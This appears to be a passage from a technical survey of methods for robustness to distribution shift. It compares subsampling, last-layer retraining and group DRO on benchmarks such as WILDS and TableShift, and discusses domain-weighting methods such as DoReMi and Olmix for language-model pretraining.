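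Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, attribute the benefit to the tails of the data. In an example with one input, 10,000 majority examples are drawn from N(−3.5, 1) and 100 minority examples from N(3.5, 1). The boundary lies halfway between the largest majority point and the smallest minority point. The most extreme of 10,000 normal draws is typically about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean, and the most extreme of 100 about 2.5. The largest majority point is therefore at about 0.35, the smallest minority point at about 1.0, and the boundary at about 0.67. The minority's error rate is then 0.23 per cent, ten times what it would be with the boundary at 0.

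With 100 examples of each class, both classes reach equally far on average, so the average boundary is at 0. Chance typically moves the boundary by about 0.3 in either direction, but the error stays below 0.1 per cent. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare subsampling with unweighted ERM, but the argument also applies to upweighting, since weights do not move the extreme points.

Discarding data doesn't help if the data have no tails, and it can make the classifier slightly worse. Ten thousand draws from a uniform distribution extend hardly any further than 100 do, so the boundary is already close to the middle.

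When the groups rather than the classes differ in size, the tails of the data tilt the boundary. Suppose one feature indicates the type of bird and another the background. The large groups' extreme points lie closer to the boundary than the small groups' do, and the separator gains margin on them by also using the background. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that ERM then converges to a classifier that relies on the background and has a higher worst-group error than subsampling. The proof assumes that the large groups' extremes exceed the small groups' by at least the distance between the two background means. For normal data and groups of 10,000 and 100, that distance can be at most about 1.3 standard deviations, so the theorem covers only fairly weak spurious features.

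The theory also covers only linear classifiers on separable data whose classes move further apart as the sample grows. To test its relevance, Chaudhuri and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ERM network on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63 to 88 per cent on Waterbirds and from 36 to 83 per cent on CelebA. The gains were almost the same when the classifier used only four combinations of the network's features. Histograms showed that the leading feature had tails on Waterbirds, as the theory requires. But a worst-group error of over 10 per cent in four dimensions suggests that the groups overlap, in which case the data are not separable and ordinary weights, which the experiment did not include, might have worked too.

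In Wang and colleagues' experiments on a small CelebA sample, subsampling had a worst-group accuracy of 72.1 per cent, compared with 43.1 for weighted cross-entropy, 53.3 for the weighted polynomial loss and 66.5 for that loss combined with group DRO. Subsampling used only 33 images per group, 132 of the original 3,255, and its accuracy varied a lot between runs (standard error 8.6 points). On cats and dogs, it reached 58.5 per cent, no better than unweighted training, probably because discarding nine tenths of the cats left the network too few to learn from.

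### Retraining only the last layer

One way to avoid that drawback is to learn the features from all the data and use balanced data only for the final classifier. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their version deep feature reweighting. They train a network by ERM, freeze everything except the last layer, and refit that layer by regularised logistic regression on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. Refitting takes minutes on a single processor even for large ImageNet models, and it also reduced those models' reliance on backgrounds and textures.

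The method can work only if a network trained with ERM has learned the relevant features despite relying on the wrong ones. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for networks trained with ERM on different versions of the data.

| Training data | Original test images | Birds on grey |
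|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to bird type | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird type in 95 per cent of images | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that never saw a bird on the wrong background could recognise birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. It made errors on the original images because it gave the background too much influence. But all these networks began from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which already contain a good deal of information about birds.

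A second experiment used networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and the harder picture determined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it entirely, and their accuracy was zero in the worst group. A new last layer, fitted to balanced data, still predicted the label well if the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in only 95 or 99 per cent of training images, the new layer did nearly as well as a network trained without the digits, even on the photographs.

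These results suggest that ERM's main fault on such benchmarks is how it combines features, which is much easier to fix than missing features. They also help explain why reweighting a whole network achieves so little. The last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network and, as in Nguyen's method, is trained on examples that the features have not already fitted. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on the original training examples worked significantly less well.

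New examples alone are not enough, though. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set. The paper's initial hypothesis was neural collapse, in which the training features of each class shrink towards a single point, leaving a classifier dominated by the majority groups. But this did not seem to happen within the usual number of epochs on four benchmarks. The paper also examines two variants that succeed without explicitly balancing the groups, and attributes their success mainly to accidental balancing. This happens easily on Waterbirds, where the standard validation set shows each type of bird equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

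Last-layer retraining therefore still depends on group labels, or a good substitute for them, in the held-out set. It also cannot use information that the network discards before its last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) instead fits the new classifier to selected features from every layer, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

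## Do these methods help on realistic benchmarks?

Most of the gains described so far come from researchers testing their own methods, often on datasets built to contain the shift being studied. The gains are usually smaller in larger comparisons, where one team tunes many methods under the same rules. On images and text, methods that use group labels still beat ERM when source and target contain the same groups, but they rarely help when the target contains new groups. On tabular data, no robust method has consistently beaten ordinary tree-based models.

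### Shifts from deployed systems

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use. They tuned every method on validation data with a similar but separate shift, such as photographs from cameras used for neither training nor testing. Higher scores are better, and most are percentages.

| Task | New in the target | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
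| Animal species in camera-trap photos | cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | laboratory batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Biological activity of molecules | molecular structures | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Wheat heads in field photos | places and times | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | years | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellite images (correlation) | countries | 0.45 | 0.39 |
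| Ratings from product reviews | reviewers | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | nothing, only proportions | 56.0 | 70.0 |

Group DRO scored lower than ERM on the nine tasks with new domains, although a few of these differences are within the noise. It scored 14 points higher than ERM on toxic comments, the only task where the target contains the same groups as the source. This pattern fits the theory, since data from a new hospital are not a mixture of the training groups. Sagawa also led the original work on group DRO, so the comparison is not independent, but most of its results are unfavourable to her method.

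Simple balancing might account for about ten of the 14 points. Two other methods, which penalise differences between domains, reached about 66 per cent on the comments. Koh and colleagues attribute this result to their implementation, which sampled minority examples more often.

New data helped far more than any of the methods. When Koh and colleagues replaced part of the satellite training set with images from the target years, worst-region accuracy rose from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent. Training on the target can also reveal performance gaps that shift does not cause. One task used data on New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90 per cent of the stops, and training on those groups alone did not reduce the disparity. Koh and colleagues suspect that the data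 on these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and reweighting cannot remove such noise.

### Simple balancing and a well-tuned ERM

For shifts between known groups, the natural alternative to group DRO is to train on a balanced dataset. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the two on four standard datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

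| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Classes sampled equally | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Groups sampled equally | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Groups cut to equal size | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
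| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The ERM row changes the comparison most. In the original group DRO experiments, tuned ERM reached 47.8 per cent on CelebA and 63.7 on Waterbirds. With the wider search, group DRO's advantage over ERM shrinks from 41 points to 7 on CelebA and from 28 to under 2 on Waterbirds.

Without MultiNLI, group DRO and equal sampling of groups both average 81.3 per cent, and cutting the groups to equal size averages 82.2. On MultiNLI, group DRO beats balancing by more than eight points, which is much larger than the noise. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words mislead the network in only a small part of that dataset (about 7 per cent of its sentence pairs contain one), so full balancing gives up too much to remove a mild spurious correlation. For example, cutting the six groups to equal size leaves only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs.

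Subsampling did so well on other benchmarks that it raises doubts about them. On Waterbirds it left only 224 training images, 56 from each of four groups, and training on these gave the highest score. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the weighting methods make poor use of the data that subsampling discards. The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain why so few images were enough.

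Subsampling also depended least on regularisation, as the maximum-margin theory predicts. When the choice was limited to models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, its average fell by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for equal sampling of groups and 10.3 for group DRO.

### Four kinds of mixture shift

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings per method, with three repeats of the best. They divided mixture shift into four kinds and described each dataset by its mix of the four. In one experiment they used no group labels, so they balanced the training data by class, either when learning the features or when training the final classifier. The last two columns give the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

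| Kind of shift | What is unusual in the source | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | an attribute goes with one class | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | some classes are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | an attribute is rare in every class | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | an attribute is absent | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods improve robustness only to spurious correlation and class imbalance. This is partly because group labels were missing. Balancing the classes does not make a rare attribute more common, so it could not be expected to help with attribute imbalance. On MultiNLI, which they classify as attribute imbalance, group DRO scored 64.1 per cent without group labels and 76.0 with them, while ERM scored 66.4 and 66.8. Group labels cannot help with an attribute that is absent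 from the source data.

Averaged over all 12 datasets without group labels, worst-group accuracy was 59.9 per cent for ERM, 57.8 for CVaR DRO, 63.6 for class weights, 64.5 for group DRO with the classes as its groups, and 66.2 for last-layer retraining. These averages depend heavily on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where group DRO reached 74.7 per cent and ERM 41.7. On the other 11 datasets, group DRO's average gain over ERM was 2.0 points.

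With group labels, Yang and colleagues' results resemble those of Idrissi and colleagues. On the same four datasets, group weights averaged 79.5 per cent, group DRO 78.6 and ERM 65.6, and group DRO was again clearly better than group weights only on MultiNLI. For this comparison, Yang and colleagues chose the settings on the test data, which biases every score upwards. Group DRO gained 13 points over ERM and group weights gained 14, compared with 7 and 5 in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison. The gains are larger mainly because ERM scored eight points lower than it did there.

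Worst-group accuracy also does not reflect losses in precision, the share of predictions of a class that are right. On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6 to 89.0 per cent, but the lowest precision of any class fell from 76.4 to 61.5 per cent. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off across datasets and consider it alarming for medical diagnosis, where low precision can mean many false alarms.

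### How validation data change the ranking

All these methods have settings to tune, and the validation data determine which settings each method uses in the comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for unseen domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. It compares nine methods on seven datasets under three such rules and finds that carefully implemented ERM matches the state of the art.

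The evidence is less clear on whether validation data should come from outside the source. Koh and colleagues report that shifted validation data did as well as source validation data or better on their own datasets, but that source validation data gave better results on the datasets of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. If a dataset has only a few domains, such as cartoons and photographs, performance on one held-out domain may be a poor guide to performance on the next. A held-out set of cameras resembles the target much more closely when the dataset has hundreds of cameras.

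Group labels in the validation data have a larger and more consistent effect. The table shows how the averages reported by Idrissi and colleagues change when settings are chosen by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Classes sampled equally | 76.2 | 63.1 |
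| Groups sampled equally | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Subsampling overtakes group DRO, and Just Train Twice falls below ERM. ERM with group labels only in the validation set (73.5) also beats group DRO with group labels only in the training set (65.6). Someone who can label only a small set would therefore do better to label the validation data first.

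A better stopping rule can replace much of the information in group labels. Yang and colleagues tested rules for deciding when to stop training without those labels. Compared with the best possible stopping time, stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class lost an average of 2.4 points, and stopping at the highest overall accuracy lost 10.2. On CheXpert the losses were 0.4 and 30.9 points. The worst-class rule still lost 5.0 points on CelebA. It requires only class labels, which any validation set has. It probably works because the worst group often belongs to the class on which the model does worst, and it would miss a group on which the model does badly within an otherwise easy class.

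### Pretraining and model size

Better pretraining can provide much of the benefit of a robust method. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer of fixed size from three starting points. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with settings chosen on group-labelled validation data.

| Images used in pretraining | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, last layer retrained | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, last layer retrained |
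|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 51.2 | 80.4 | 40.4 | 70.1 |
| 14 million | 69.9 | 87.2 | 47.5 | 69.1 |
| 3.6 billion | 82.7 | 87.5 | 48.7 | 72.5 |

As the pretraining set grows, the advantage of last-layer retraining falls from 29 points to 5 on Waterbirds, but on CheXpert it is still 24 points with the largest set. This is presumably because everyday photographs teach a network a good deal about birds but little about chest X-rays. Better features also do not solve the problem of CheXpert's rare classes, because the classifier still learns its threshold from unbalanced data.

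Performance does not depend only on the amount of pretraining data. The same network, started from CLIP weights trained on 2.3 billion image-caption pairs, reached only 39.6 per cent on Waterbirds under ERM. This comparison changes the training method as well as the data, because CLIP learns from captions, whereas the networks in the table learned from class labels or hashtags.

There is less evidence on model size. On CivilComments, DistilBERT, a version of BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters, scored 59.6 per cent under ERM, while BERT scored 66.2. Retraining the last layer narrowed the difference, raising DistilBERT to 67.6 and BERT to 69.7. Robust methods may therefore help weaker models more, but this evidence comes from only one pair of models, both very small by current standards.

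### Tabular data

Covariate weighting has its longest record on tabular data, such as surveys and medical records. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, trying 100 settings for each method. The shifts include new regions, schools and types of insurance. With the best tree-based model, accuracy fell between source and target by 1.3 points on the least affected task, predicting income, and by 34.5 points on the most affected, predicting whether students at other schools answer correctly.

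No method, including chi-squared, CVaR and group DRO, consistently beat gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and do nothing special about shift. Robust methods tended to have a smaller gap between source and target accuracy because they did worse on the source without doing better on the target. Across all tasks and methods, accuracy on the target rose with accuracy on the source (correlation 0.81).

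This is evidence against DRO as people would normally use it on tabular data, but less clear evidence against the objective itself, because Gardner and colleagues trained every DRO model as a plain neural network, which often does worse than trees on such data. An initial test with other architectures gave broadly the same results. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, found that tree ensembles did well across subgroups with less tuning, while methods designed for robustness or fairness often did badly on measures other than the one they target.

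The methods in the comparison also had no information about the target, which rules out importance weighting. The gap between source and target was larger where class frequencies changed more (correlation 0.71). An obvious remedy, which was not tested, is to estimate the target's class frequencies from unlabelled inputs with Lipton and colleagues' method and weight the classes accordingly. Group DRO over the classes is a poor substitute because it optimises for the hardest class rather than the frequencies that actually occur. The label-shift methods in the comparison often lowered accuracy on both source and target.

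### Did the inputs change, or the labels?

Whether any weighting of inputs can help depends on how much of the loss comes from a change in P(Y|X). WhyShift, a tabular benchmark by Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong (2023), separates the two causes by comparing source and target on a distribution S of inputs that both contain. Write μ_s(x) and μ_t(x) for the model's average loss at input x under the source and target labels. The increase in loss then splits into three parts:

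$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\mu_t]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\mu_s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\mu_s]}_{\text{change in }X}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_t-\mu_s]}_{\text{change in }P(Y|X)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\mu_t]-\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_t]}_{\text{change in }X}$$

The middle term keeps the inputs fixed and changes only the labels. Suppose 80 per cent of loan applicants in the source are employees and 20 per cent are self-employed, and the target reverses these shares. A model's error rate is 10 per cent for employees and 20 per cent for the self-employed in the source, and 20 and 30 per cent in the target. Its overall error rises from 12 to 28 per cent. If S contains equal numbers of each group, the three terms are 3, 10 and 3 percentage points.

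Weights based on employment status can address at most the six points that come from the change in inputs, and cannot address the other ten. They may not recover even those six, because self-employed applicants may be harder to predict, and a flexible model may already predict them as well as the data allow. Calculating the split requires labelled data from the target, so it can help in choosing a remedy only once some target labels are available.

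*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that image datasets mostly have shifts in X, because people label a photograph in much the same way wherever it comes from. Tables, however, often leave out variables that affect the outcome, so P(Y|X) changes when those variables change. The source data may then provide little information about the target, so the paper adds outside information by encoding each record with a language model.

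Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggest the opposite for their own tasks, that changes in inputs may explain most of the loss of accuracy that source accuracy and class frequencies don't. Their evidence is that a model's predictions changed more where the inputs had changed more. But a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so this would be true however much P(Y|X) had changed. Neither their measure of the change in inputs nor their measure of the change in P(Y|X) was clearly related to the loss of accuracy.

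### Where the evidence stands

The large comparisons date from 2020 to 2023, and their image and text results come mostly from networks about the size of ResNet-50 and BERT. More recent work uses newer models and studies the training data itself, but it keeps many of the same baselines and practices. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) still describes resampling as a simple and effective baseline, and studies which group proportions in the training data work best. *ProME* (2026) infers groups for training but uses true group labels in the validation set to choose a model.

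On tabular data, *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies a pretrained tabular model to three TableShift datasets and six WhyShift settings. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* compares the method it proposes with 30 others on six datasets, using no true group labels for training or model selection. This makes the test more realistic than most earlier ones, though the comparison is not independent.

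The table below gives gains over each study's own tuned ERM, in percentage points. ERM was much stronger in some studies than in others, so gains from different studies are not directly comparable. None of the four large comparisons tested importance weights estimated from target inputs.

| Method | Information required | Shift tested | Gain over tuned ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | group labels in training and validation | known groups, four datasets (Idrissi and colleagues) | +7.0 on average, +1.6 to +10.4 |
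| Groups cut to equal size | group labels in training and validation | same four datasets | +5.3 on average |
| Groups sampled equally | group labels in training and validation | same four datasets | +4.9 on average |
| Classes sampled equally | group labels in validation | same four datasets | +2.7 on average |
| Just Train Twice | group labels in validation | same four datasets | +0.6 on average |
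| Last-layer retraining | class labels only | mixed, 12 datasets (Yang and colleagues) | +6.3 on average |
| Group DRO over classes | class labels only | same 12 datasets | +4.6 on average, +2.0 without CheXpert |
| Class weights | class labels only | same 12 datasets | +3.7 on average |
| CVaR DRO | class labels only | same 12 datasets | −2.1 on average |
| Group DRO over domains | domain labels, shifted validation data | new domains, nine datasets (Koh and colleagues) | below ERM on all nine |
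| Chi-squared and CVaR DRO | source data only | tabular, 15 tasks (Gardner and colleagues) | no consistent gain over boosted trees |

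## Do weighting and robust optimisation help in training language models?

Weighting loses its effect in networks that fit every training example, but a language model in pretraining usually doesn't fit them all. It learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and it typically trains on each passage only once. Most text also has several plausible continuations, so the loss stays well above zero. Different sources of text then compete for the model's capacity, and their weights can still affect the model at the end of training.

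Developers usually apply the weights by sampling, so a source with a weight of 0.2 supplies a fifth of the tokens. Doubling a source's weight then adds new examples rather than giving old ones more influence, until the source runs out and training has to repeat it. Fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model using a much smaller dataset, often makes several passes over the data, which can make the effect of the weights fade again.

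### Worst-case training over topics

Adding text from other topics to the training data can make a language model worse on the topic of interest. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a model on restaurant reviews, and its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on other reviews was 32. When the training data were 10 per cent reviews and 90 per cent news, the perplexity rose to 43.

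Ordinary CVaR made things much worse. At α = 0.2, the perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst fifth of sentences can consist of garbled text that resembles no real target. Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics with a clustering algorithm and let only the topic proportions shift. They also subtracted from each topic's loss L_z an estimate H_z of the lowest loss achievable on it. Their objective, topic CVaR, is

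$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_z q_z\big(L_z(\theta)-H_z\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_z\le\frac{p_z}{\alpha},\;\;\sum_z q_z=1$$

where p_z is the topic's share of the training data. At α = 0.2, a topic with a share of 10 per cent can get at most half the weight. The subtraction makes this a form of regret. Without it, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews.

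On the mixture with 10 per cent reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points. It also lowered perplexity by about 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. These results are self-reported and come from small models.

### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, kept the idea of excess loss but used robust training only to choose the data. Their method has three steps:

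1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of sources, or domains.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size by group DRO, with the domains as groups. Its loss on each token is the excess over the reference model's loss, or zero if there is no excess.
3. Average the domain weights over the proxy's training, and use them to sample the data for a large model trained in the ordinary way.

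The main experiment used the Pile, which contains text from 22 domains. The weights found with a 280-million-parameter proxy model raised the share of general web text from 11 to 61 per cent and cut that of ArXiv papers from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture had lower perplexity in all 22 domains than one trained on the default mixture. Its average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Finding the weights took 8 per cent of the compute needed to train the large model.

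This is the most favourable result for robust optimisation in pretraining, and it comes from Xie and colleagues, who developed the method. A worst-case objective normally sacrifices some domains for others, so it does not by itself explain why every domain improved. They suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, which leaves more of the training for the domains in between. On a second dataset, with eight domains, one round of the method did about as well as equal weights. A second round, starting from the new weights, matched weights tuned on the test tasks.

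Their own results also raise doubts about the robust training step. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's average log perplexity on the Pile for each proxy size.

| Proxy model | Average log perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (default mixture) | 1.64 |
| 70 million parameters | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 1.54 |

The largest proxy gave a worse mixture than the 280-million-parameter one, although it should have resembled the final model most closely, and it put the most weight on a different web source. Its domain weights were still useful, but it had higher perplexity in every domain than a normally trained model of the same size. Xie and colleagues suspect that the group DRO optimiser works less well for larger models.

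### Comparisons with simple mixtures

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested DoReMi and several other methods against stratified sampling, which gives every domain an equal share and needs no extra training. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, a public pretraining dataset. The table shows the average test perplexity with equal shares and how much DoReMi changed it. In the last column, DoReMi had at most a quarter as much training to find its weights.

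| Domains | Equal shares | Change with DoReMi | Change with DoReMi, short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| GitHub, C4 (web text) | 36.0 | +5.3 | +1.8 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| ArXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Common Crawl (web text), GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | +1.2 |
| All seven | 26.4 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

With full-length runs, DoReMi beat equal shares on three of the six combinations, by at most 0.4 points, and trailed by up to 6.9 points elsewhere. Shorter runs gave better weights on three combinations and worse ones on the other three, so the weights seem to depend heavily on how long the proxy trains.

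One explanation, from *Aioli*, is that DoReMi's update implicitly assumes that training on a domain reduces the loss only on that domain, whereas training on one kind of text often helps with another. Across datasets, methods whose assumptions were closer to the measured effects tended to do better, though the relationship was only moderate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DoReMi because it measures average perplexity, not the worst excess loss, which DoReMi targets. The comparison also comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, which beat equal shares on all six combinations but by only 0.27 perplexity points on average.

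In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared DoReMi with SlimPajama's natural proportions, using models with 1.5 billion parameters, and found small overall gains. They had no mixing method of their own in the comparison. With 6 billion training tokens, DoReMi lowered the overall log perplexity from 4.22 to 4.13 but did worse on three of the seven domains. On GitHub, log perplexity rose from 2.64 to 3.42, which more than doubles the perplexity and is a poor result for a method meant to protect the worst domain. With 30 billion tokens, the overall gain was only 0.02, but six of the seven domains improved.

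Liang and colleagues also report higher accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question: 25.8 per cent against 25.3 at the smaller scale, and 26.0 against 25.5 at the larger. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so these scores are almost no evidence either way. An online method that adjusts the mixture during the main run had an overall log perplexity of 3.43 at the larger scale, against 3.56 for DoReMi.

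*Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), which also proposes a competing method, reports a similar ranking. A GPT-2 Medium model averaged 35.4 per cent accuracy on nine tasks when trained with equal shares of each data domain, 36.5 with DoReMi, 37.2 with a simple method based on current losses, and 37.9 with the paper's own method.

### Why small runs can give the wrong mixture

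DoReMi assumes that the best weights for a small model also suit a large one, but *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* finds that the best mixture changes with model size. In its 2026 experiments, larger models did best with more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. The survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that weights may not transfer to a new architecture or tokenizer.

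The length of training also matters. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) show that the ranking of domains sometimes reversed when they used ten times as much data. They also found that DoReMi's weights oscillated strongly during training. They attribute this to one-pass training, in which every batch is new and gives a noisy measure of each domain's loss. Training in a single pass therefore makes the weights harder to learn, even though it keeps them relevant. Their alternative learns a probability distribution over the weights, which changed much more smoothly in their tests.

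Repetition is a more specific cause, and developers can control it. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with WikiText, a much smaller set of good Wikipedia articles (117 million tokens), to find the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 85 per cent web text and 15 per cent WikiText, which repeats WikiText about five times.

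Weighting the domains to match the target would have meant training on WikiText alone and repeating it 32 times. The target loss is the right one to minimise, but there is too little target text to minimise it well. This problem doesn't show up in a run with a sixteenth of the tokens, where training on WikiText alone repeats it only twice and was the best mixture. Using that mixture for the full run would have set WikiText's share 85 percentage points too high.

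The remedy is to shrink the datasets in proportion to the run. A short run that uses a sixteenth of the tokens and a sixteenth of WikiText repeats the articles as often as the full run does. The table gives the error in the predicted share of web text, in percentage points.

| Model size (parameters) | Full WikiText in the short run | WikiText reduced to match |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 | 55 |
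| 124 million | 65 | 20 |
| 345 million | 75 | 10 |
| 757 million | 75 | 5 |
| 1.17 billion | 85 | 10 |

The correction fails for the smallest model. That model did best with about 24 repetitions at full length, and in the short run it had too few distinct articles to learn from. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with medical abstracts in place of WikiText. Their evidence comes mostly from single runs, and the longest used under 4 billion tokens, far fewer than current large models are pretrained on. The effect should still matter at any scale where a valuable source is small.

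### Fitting the mixture to known tasks

Developers who know which abilities they want can choose the mixture directly. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how the data mixture was chosen for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They train many small models on different mixtures, fit a regression that predicts performance on each task from the domain weights, and pick the mixture with the best predicted average performance across tasks. They also limit how often the mixture can repeat any source.

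Like importance weighting, this procedure works towards a known goal rather than a worst case, but it measures how each domain affects that goal instead of estimating a density ratio. It can therefore account for domains that help one another, which DoReMi's update does not. However, it needs more small runs. *Olmix* uses three for each domain plus three more, or 75 for 24 domains, while DoReMi needs two runs in total.

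For models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the fitted mixtures improved performance on the tasks by about 12 per cent over natural proportions. The best of them matched the performance of natural proportions in a third of the steps. These are again the developers' own figures, but they suggest that domain weights can matter a great deal in one-pass training, even if DRO is not the best way to find them. In the 2025 study *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, training with weights fitted to minimise the average loss also helped, giving a score of 56 on a collection of language tasks, compared with 53 for equal weights.

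The minimum size of the test models depends on what they have to predict. In *Olmix*, models with 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures in nearly the same order as 1-billion-parameter models (a rank correlation of about 0.9), while the correlation for 1-million-parameter models was 0.73. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) found that even 70 million parameters were too few to rank mixtures reliably on three combined losses at once, and used 280 million.

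### Resampling raw text towards a target

Importance weights can also be used to select individual documents. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023) presents a method called DSIR, which represents each document by its counts of n-grams (short sequences of words). DSIR fits one simple model of these counts to a target collection and another to the raw text. A document's weight is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the raw-text model. DSIR then samples documents with probabilities that depend on these weights.

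The random draw keeps the selection varied. Suppose recipes make up half of the target but only 10 per cent of the raw text. A recipe has a weight of 5 and any other document has a weight of about 0.56, so picking the documents with the highest weights would select only recipes. Drawing documents at random in proportion to their weights makes about half of the selection recipes, as long as the raw collection is much larger than the selection. The DSIR paper proves that the selected features match the target's distribution as the raw collection grows, if the weights are correct up to a constant factor.

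That condition is hard to meet, because n-gram models treat the parts of a document as independent and multiply their ratios. If each of 500 words is 2 per cent more likely under the target, the document's weight is about 20,000. The features also ignore most word order, so they capture topic and style better than whether an argument makes sense.

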